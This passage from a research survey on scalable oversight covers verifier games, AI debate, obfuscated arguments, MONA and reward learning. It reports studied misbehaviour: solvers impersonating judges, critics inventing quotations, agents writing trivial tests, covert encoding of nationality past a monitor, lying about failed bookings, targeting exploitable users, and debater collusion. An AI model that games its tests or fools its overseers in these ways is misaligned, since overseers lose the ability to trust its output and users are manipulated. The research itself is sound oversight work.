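If the verifier uses each rule a third of the time, it is right two-thirds of the time on every instance. Its error rates on true and false claims add up to two-thirds, so the protocol is valid. But a verifier that minimizes its average loss uses rule A 90% of the time and the others 5% each, which lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.16. It then accepts 90% of unusual false claims and 10% of unusual true ones, so the error rates on unusual instances add up to 1.8. Committing first does not help, because the verifier's objective gives so little weight to these instances.

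Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace the average with the worst case. Their verifier minimizes the sum of its highest error on true claims and its highest error on false ones, while the prover tries to lower the former and raise the latter. They prove that a protocol is valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium of this game. Their loose definition of "approximate" makes this result less surprising, since it includes any verifier whose two errors add up to less than one. Training for the worst case is harder, because a finite dataset may not contain the worst instance.

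They also let the verifier ask questions over several rounds. With a single message and no soundness error, a protocol can handle only problems in the class NP, where every yes answer has a short proof that is quick to check. Allowing several rounds and some error extends this, in theory, to everything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. The framework also covers protocols with two provers, including debate, in which two models argue before a judge.

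Letting the verifier question the prover helped most in a test where the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs had the same structure. The verifier could pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for the matching node in the other. Verifiers that questioned a single prover learned to classify valid cases almost perfectly. The single-message game of Anil and colleagues brought no improvement, and neither did the two-prover protocols, where this strategy is harder to learn. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that the task suits this kind of questioning unusually well.

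The gains were smaller on a more realistic task. GPT-4o acted as the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a Python program met its specification or contained a subtle bug. The versions with questions improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of that advantage arose because the lone verifier was trained only on cases it had judged correctly, which reinforced its early tendency to reject most programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true labels during training, its average accuracy rose considerably.

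These experiments did not compute the verifier's response term either. Hammond and Adam-Day give the implicit-gradient update that includes this term, but note that the update is impractical for a large prover. They instead trained the graph models with ordinary reinforcement learning and fine-tuned the language models on successful exchanges from earlier rounds.

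## Debate between models with limited computation

A verifier that checks a single prover has to find the errors in the prover's arguments without help, while debate adds an opponent that is rewarded for pointing them out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two equally capable models argue for different answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides which one is right. The game is zero-sum. According to Quanta Magazine, Irving compared it to self-play, which has helped AI systems get better at games.

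The judge doesn't have to examine everything, because the debaters follow a single line of disagreement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes one call to a library, and the judge only has to check which version of the library the program uses. The 2018 paper proved that a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE this way, but the proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

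### When the order of commitment matters

Suppose a dishonest debater hides a flaw in one of two steps, and the opponent can check only one of them. If both have to make a definite choice, whoever commits first loses, because the other can adapt. If they can instead commit to choosing by coin flip, the follower knows that the leader will flip a coin but not how it will land, so the opponent finds the flaw half the time, whoever commits first. John von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this result to every finite zero-sum game. As long as players can commit to any probabilities over their options (a mixed strategy), each can do as well on average by leading as by following.

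A limit on computation can rule out the mixed strategies that the theorem needs, because working out the right probabilities may take too much computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define each debater's options as a finite set of functions that use limited computation, and this set need not include mixtures of those functions. The order of play changes what a designer has to prove. If the opponent follows, the designer must show that for every dishonest debater, some opponent within the computation limit beats it. If the opponent leads, the designer must show that a single opponent within the limit beats every dishonest debater, which is a much stronger requirement.

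### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano found that, in debates between people about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

For example, let x be the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can quickly check that x is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that some range does, but would have to factor x to say which. More generally, if an argument splits each claim in two ten times, it ends in 1,024 small steps. If only one step is wrong, an opponent who picks a path at random finds it in about one in a thousand debates.

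Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. But they could construct less obvious arguments of the same kind for all the physics questions they studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong, then repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent subclaims are all true is 1 in 1,024, so the argument almost certainly contains an error, but even the dishonest debater doesn't know where it is.

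A judge can't simply distrust such arguments, because a dishonest opponent can raise the same objection to a long, correct one. In both cases, one side says there must be a flaw somewhere, the other says there probably isn't, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, roughly those with a written proof that a fast randomized checker can verify. A later protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument, but debate was attractive because it avoided that work.

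### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the opponent's task. The opponent, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover decides which of these probabilities to dispute:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
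2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution over which of the subclaims are true.
4. A random draw from this distribution determines whether the subclaims support the claim (1) or not (0). If the prover said "too low", it earns this result minus the estimator's earlier probability. "Too high" earns the negative of that, and "about right" earns nothing.
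5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with the estimator's probability for it.
6. In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round until they reach 1 in the last round.

A constructed example shows how this defeats an argument with a hidden flaw. A claim rests on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. The estimator assigns the claim a probability of zero and each subclaim an equal chance of being the false one, so each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover earns nothing in step 4. If the prover objects that 90% is too low for one of the subclaims, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero.

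The soundness proof constructs an estimator like this for any prover. It fixes the prover's strategy and starts by giving every combination of answers equal probability. It then looks for a test, computed using the prover's strategy, that distinguishes the estimator's probabilities from the truth. Whenever one exists, the proof adjusts the probabilities to defeat it, and a standard result on gradient descent limits how many adjustments this can take. After the last adjustment, the prover can't reliably identify the direction in which any probability is wrong, so it gains almost nothing from disputes.

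Every adjustment uses the prover's strategy, so the prover must commit before the construction can start, and the estimator has to be the follower. The honest prover can lead because its strategy works against any estimator, regardless of how much computation it uses. In the single-prover games of the previous section, the verifier had to commit first, but here the final judgment is fixed and no verifier is being trained.

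The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training will find it. Each adjustment requires the true answers, which can take exponential computation. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, about a billion when q is ten, so the prover can use only a few subclaims per round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always learns against something close to a best response. Since the game is zero-sum, the prover then needs no response term. They report no experiments with the protocol, and current models may be poor estimators. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) found that models were overconfident even when debating copies of themselves, where the chance of winning must be 50%.

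### Correct arguments that lose

The protocol also needs a stability condition so that an honest prover can win. A decomposition is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim make the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim fails if a quarter of the favorable studies are wrong. If exactly a quarter are wrong, chosen at random, each favorable study has a 25% chance of being wrong but the claim is certain to fail, so ρ is 4.

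An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because 10% errors in their probabilities can be enough to make the conclusion look certainly false. A dishonest estimator can exploit this when the protocol's ρ is set to 2. If the argument is correct and there is one round of splitting, an honest estimator gives the claim a probability of 1, and the prover earns 0.25 in step 1. An estimator that uses the probabilities from the earlier example, as if one subclaim were false, loses nothing until the last round and then only 0.1, so it does better by lying. If the argument were 2-stable, making its conclusion look certainly false would require an error of at least 50% on some subclaim. The prover would then earn at least 0.5 in the last round, and the estimator would do better to be honest.

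Setting ρ to 10 would let the prover win with this argument, but the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows with ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. For three rounds, that is on the order of 8 debates when ρ is 2 and 1,000 when ρ is 10. With ten subclaims per round, 1,000 debates is no better than searching for the flaw at random.

The protocol therefore works badly for long proofs and other arguments in which every step is necessary. False arguments of this form also lose, so the condition limits what debate can establish but does not make it unsafe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and debate the claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

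When *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented an earlier version of the protocol, Barnes replied that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. The protocol does not solve her original examples, in which the correct arguments were themselves long and fragile. Her remaining hopes are that such cases are rare in practice, or that some protocol can detect when the debaters could have found a flaw.

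That earlier version also had an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. The two kinds of probability can differ a lot. If exactly one of ten subclaims is false, each is 90% likely to be true, but the tenth is certainly false once the other nine turn out to be true.

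The corrected theorem covers every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. It guarantees correct answers on a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of questions, provided that, on nearly all questions, the prover has a stable decomposition and can correctly answer all its subclaims. This requirement is demanding, since 95% accuracy with ρ = 2 and three rounds requires each condition to hold on 99.94% of questions.

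### Removing the opponent

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer without an opponent. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF because the adviser only has to convince the judge.

Most experiments before 2025 used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and hid the story from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read the story and quote from it. A judge who heard only one adviser, a setup called consultancy, could not tell whether contrary evidence did not exist or the adviser was hiding it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also traced many errors in consultancy to hearing one side. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge directly, according to the summary in *An Approach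 to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

Many of these comparisons also made consultancy look worse by assigning the adviser a wrong answer to defend. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model instead argued for its own solution to a programming or logic problem. In the debate version, a critic (the same model in another role) could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score that weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally.

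| Task | Debater | Judge | Debate compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The two small differences are not statistically significant, and a simpler prompt halved the gain in the top row. Where debate helped, the judge mainly accepted fewer wrong solutions. Based on five pairs of models, Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit.

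*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also found that human judges did better with debate. The 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then chose again after reading an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and stayed about the same with consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started ten points lower, so its gain overstates the advantage of debate, and 57.6% is not far above guessing. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase was not significant. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to about 79%.

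### Training the debaters

These experiments did not train the debaters, although the 2018 proposal presented debate as a training method. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on QuALITY and raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%. Training a consultant to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces human judges. The judge was the weaker Flash Lite, kept frozen. It saw only the solution in the baseline, but also saw a critique in the debate version. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's.

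Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy leveled off at a peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The plateau matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

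It is less clear whether the critic has to keep adapting. Kenton and colleagues report that frozen critics did no better than the baseline in preliminary runs. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment found instead that adding a critic reduced overfitting to the judge on programming and formal-proof problems, but that optimizing the critic made no measurable difference. The group approximated training with selection, sampling 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques of each solution. The critic picked the most damaging critique from a small sample, and the solver picked the solution that survived best, which solves the leader-follower problem by enumeration.

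The two results may be compatible. Selection only finds answers that the untrained model would already write sometimes, while reinforcement learning can develop a trick that works on every question and that a frozen critic never learns to expose. Arcadia's main experiments also covered only 28 questions, and the group calls its evidence on critic optimization inconclusive.

### One model in both roles

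Kenton and colleagues trained a single set of weights to play both solver and critic. Sharing weights has an advantage in theory, because prover-estimator debate assumes the estimator knows what the prover knows. Irving acknowledged in the discussion of the 2025 version that a stronger or very different prover could construct arguments the estimator can't defend against.

Sharing weights can also hide failures. Apart from penalties, the two roles' rewards always add up to one, so the average reward is one half whether both roles are improving or neither is. Kenton and colleagues point out that the roles may interfere with each other's learning. A critic that shares the solver's weights may also have the same blind spots, so an error that neither role recognizes can go unchallenged in the debate.

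Kenton and colleagues measured progress by matching each version of the solver and the critic against slightly earlier and later opponents. The solver seemed to improve for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%, with no clear cycling. But all these opponents came from the same run. A harder test would be to freeze the finished solver and train a separate critic against it, as Anil and colleagues did with their verifiers.

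### The judge as a target

Both debaters earn rewards by convincing the judge, so a zero-sum game between them doesn't protect the judge from either. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote very long critiques and won on almost every problem. Right and wrong solutions then earn nearly the same reward, which leaves the solver little to learn from. Limiting critiques to 150 words kept training stable, but the limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

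The critic still exploited the judge within these limits by using bold text and capital letters, and with a weaker judge it invented quotations from the solution. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute part of the critic's advantage to moving second, which lets it adapt each critique to a finished solution. They see this advantage as partly intended, because developers would deploy only the solver's first answer and want it to withstand the strongest possible attack. Letting the solver reply to the critique made the weaker judge's verdicts more accurate, though the solver also began using capital letters and accusations.

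Even an honest critic may fail to help a judge that reasons badly. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), 11 of 12 wrong verdicts on a logic task came from the judge's logical errors, often after the losing debater had identified the flaw. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true answers, it learned to recognize correct solutions but made only slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth.

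Several judges may be harder to exploit than one. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, weighting and combining people's votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining model judges improved accuracy significantly. Adding judges also doesn't help with errors that they all share. Prover-estimator debate has the same weakness because it treats human judgment in the last round as correct, and Irving accepts that a systematic human bias could break its guarantee.

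The debaters could also stop opposing each other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that if both can earn a reward when both answers seem good, each gains by not pointing out the other's mistakes. Constant-sum rewards remove that incentive within a single debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that already misaligned models might still collude to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before a model develops misaligned goals.

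## Training that ignores the response on purpose

In most of the earlier cases, leaving out the response term made the leader do worse on its own objective. But some followers are people, or rewards learned from people, and including the term gives the leader an incentive to change them.

Suppose a user's taste is a number m, which starts at 0, and the user rates a response y at m − (y − m)². Responses closer to the user's taste rate higher, and users with a higher m are easier to please. Reading y moves the user's taste halfway from 0 to y, so m = y/2. At y = 0, the direct part of the leader's gradient, which holds m fixed, is zero, so a leader that ignores the change in taste stays there. The part of the gradient that accounts for this change is 0.5 at y = 0. A leader that includes it raises y to 1, where the rating is 0.25 instead of 0. With the original taste, the user would rate that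 response −1, so the whole gain comes from changing the user's taste.

### Hidden incentives to change the data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change the distribution of their own inputs. A news recommender trained to predict clicks can become more accurate by modeling its users better, but also by making them more predictable or driving away the unpredictable ones. The sampling term in SAIL creates a similar incentive, since it favors pairs with predictable labels. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the behavior would improve performance but the learner acts as if it would not. Leaving out the response term is one way to hide an incentive.

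The researchers use a prisoner's dilemma to test whether an incentive stays hidden. The agent plays against its own previous action, and defecting earns it half a point more in the current round but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agent to count only the current round's reward, so it should defect. They treat cooperation as failure because the agent would be giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

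Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method almost always passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still optimized only its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score higher, so the outer loop copied them. Agents in large populations often failed the test, and shorter intervals between replacements made failure more likely.

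Failures occurred even when the outer loop compared learners after every round. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward is usually higher. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, can fail in the same way without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that counted only immediate reward cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so it estimated the value of cooperating mostly from rounds that followed cooperation.

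One remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so that a different learner receives the later benefit. This lowered cooperation nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners. Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic and users who dislike what they see come back less often. Population-based training made that recommender accurate sooner, but once accuracy exceeded 60%, it also changed the users more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

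A developer who removes the response term from the gradient can therefore restore its effect by accident through an outer loop, for example by training several short-sighted models and releasing whichever one keeps the most users.

### Agents that influence their own reward

The follower can also be a reward function that the agent learns while it acts. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to value. The parent's answer determines which career the child values. The child will earn a reward of 10 if the answer is banking and 1 if it is medicine, because banking is easier to succeed in.

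The paper defines two conditions for learning a reward safely:

- Learning is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities.
- Learning is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, so the agent's actions can only reveal it. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

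| What the child knows about the parents | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| Their answers are independent, and either is equally likely | Yes | No |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | No | No |

When the answers are independent, the child cannot change the odds but can still change the outcome by choosing whom to ask, which can be enough for manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides which color an agent plays in chess, and its goal is for that color to win. If the agent can reverse its goal before the flip, so that it wants its opponent's color to win, each color is still equally likely to be the one it favors. But the agent now only has to lose, which is much easier.

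A riggable agent may even accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose there is a one-point penalty for asking the mother, and the parents disagree as in the bottom row. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it gets by asking the father. Yet asking her is worse under both reward functions, since the child gets 9 instead of 10 if it becomes a banker and 0 instead of 1 if it becomes a doctor.

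Ignoring the response prevents this. A child that kept its estimate fixed, with equal weight on each career, would value asking the mother at 4.5 and asking the father at 5.5, and would avoid the penalty. But it would see no value in honest advice. In the paper's grid version, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and the agent can walk to the money or the stethoscope with or without asking first. When the parents always agree, asking the father and following his advice is worth 5.2 on average. An agent with a fixed estimate goes straight for the money, which is worth 4.9.

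Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the value of learning. The designer defines the reward as whatever the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy, such as asking the mother. The agent can find out what she would have said but cannot change it. When both parents would say doctor, this agent goes to the stethoscope, while an ordinary agent avoids asking and takes the money. The designer must specify a lot in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, but such modifications are also how people would correct its mistakes.

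### MONA: short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) applies this idea to agents that act over several steps. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses actions for their immediate reward plus all the reward expected later, so it can gain by changing how its later actions will be evaluated. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead train the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

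r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a).

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. The algorithm splits each episode into single steps before updating the policy, so a later reward never reinforces an earlier action.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent an incentive to influence its current state and rewards, but not later ones. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, where the agent needs at least two steps to earn the undeserved reward.

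Experiments in three environments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving both methods the same rewards at each step. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and for code that passed them. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to make the tests trivial. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. This agent earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

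MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests to help with the next step, but it did not reward good coverage. Ten copies of one correct test earn the same first-step reward as ten varied ones. MONA's success here may therefore depend partly on the kind of tests the model wrote before training, as with other ties between best responses.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct label, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Correct decisions earned 1 and wrong ones −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about that much. Ordinary training scored higher because its agent had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same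 finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score but did not affect MONA's.

A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the penalty does not seem to have caused the agent to signal covertly through tone. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded such mentions, and the agent still used tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

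The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the original project's released data. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while MONA's rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always hacked, the agent unlearned the hack, so MONA's success did not depend on the agent failing to discover it.

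### What MONA gives up

In MONA, foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent will not learn a plan that the overseer cannot recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Such a move would be hard to learn with MONA because an overseer would not have approved of it.

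How much performance MONA loses depends on the quality of the overseer's approval. If the overseer could judge each action by the best result achievable afterwards, MONA would find an optimal policy. If the overseer instead judges each action by what an expert would achieve afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it can improve on the expert's choice at each step. In Camera Dropbox, noisy approval made short-sighted agents less reliable. Lengthening their planning horizon helped them complete the task but eventually allowed the hack.

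Basing approval on results to improve it can undo MONA's protection. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model and using its decision as the approval score. The agent learned to convey nationality to the frozen model through tone. If the overseer waited for the real outcome and used it as approval, MONA would be the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

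Heath tested approval from small classifiers that had learned to predict intended behavior and hacking. The best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, versus about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

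Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people may not understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' reward hacks. Even in future systems, choosing between trained models could weaken MONA. The hacking agent in the programming task had the higher measured reward, so a developer who chose between finished agents on that measure would pick it.

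### Training on users' approval

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that need only one step, and flattery is one of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how far such hacks can go. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings:

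- In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use when users wanted approval for them.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

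The therapy and political conversations lasted a single turn, so the model had no later turn to plan for. Training over up to ten turns was unstable and did not make the behavior significantly worse. A short horizon therefore does not protect against manipulation that immediately earns a good rating.

The harm can also be hard to notice. When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The users were simulated and their feedback was deliberately exploitable,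 so the experiments show that training can teach a model this behavior, but they don't measure how often real users would reward it.

Later work disagrees about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are sycophantic, and half of the sycophantic answers and 30% of the honest ones earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The optimal policy is sycophantic 23% of the time with a KL penalty of weight 1, and 29% with a weight of 0.25. The reward stays fixed throughout, so there is no response term to leave out.

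*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every checkpoint of fully open training pipelines and finds that it arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes mixed earlier evidence. One study found sycophancy in pretrained models, but a later test did not find it in OpenAI's pretrained models. Yet in a widely used preference dataset, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. These findings are compatible if early training produces the sycophantic answers and preference training sometimes makes them more common.

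### When a short-sighted leader still causes harm

A leader with no incentive to change its follower can still change it. Suppose the user from the opening example now gives the highest rating to responses 0.1 above their current taste, m, and each response moves that taste halfway toward it. A policy that matches the latest ratings produces y = m + 0.1, so the user's taste rises by 0.05 per round, from 0 to 5 after 100 rounds. If the taste instead settles halfway between its original value of 0 and the latest response, the policy stops at y = 0.2. In this second case, ignoring how the user's taste responds limits the harm only because something outside the loop keeps the taste tied to its original value.

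Alignment collapse in iterative RLHF is a similar drift, but Gauthier and colleagues reduced it by adding a version of the response term, whereas the remedy in this section is to leave that term out. Three facts help explain why the cases need different treatment.

One consideration is whether something outside the game sets the follower's target. In the simulations of alignment collapse, a response's true utility does not depend on the policy, so retraining can correct the reward model's errors, and the policy can benefit from anticipating those corrections. But a user whose tastes have changed may sincerely give a high rating, and more ratings from that user will not reveal a mistake.

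A fixed target is not enough if the leader can shift the follower away from it through the examples the leader supplies. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the reward model's target was fixed, but the policy could still raise the good answer's score by sometimes giving the terrible one.

Whether training should account for the follower's response also depends on which player the follower's errors hurt. A verifier loses when a prover deceives it, so anticipating the prover makes it more careful. A policy rewarded with whatever score the reward model gives can gain from the reward model's mistakes, and anticipating those mistakes can help it find more of them. It can therefore make sense, in the same game, to train the verifier to anticipate the prover and the prover to ignore how the verifier will respond.

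RLHF combines these situations because the reward model learns from people whose judgments may also change, but a developer can treat the two responses differently. Gauthier and colleagues derive a steering term that includes the reward model's retraining but holds human judgments fixed, so the policy is not rewarded for changing what people like. The policy may still change the raters as a side effect, and their later ratings would then favor the change. Detecting this requires judgments the policy has not influenced, such as ratings from people who have not used the model.
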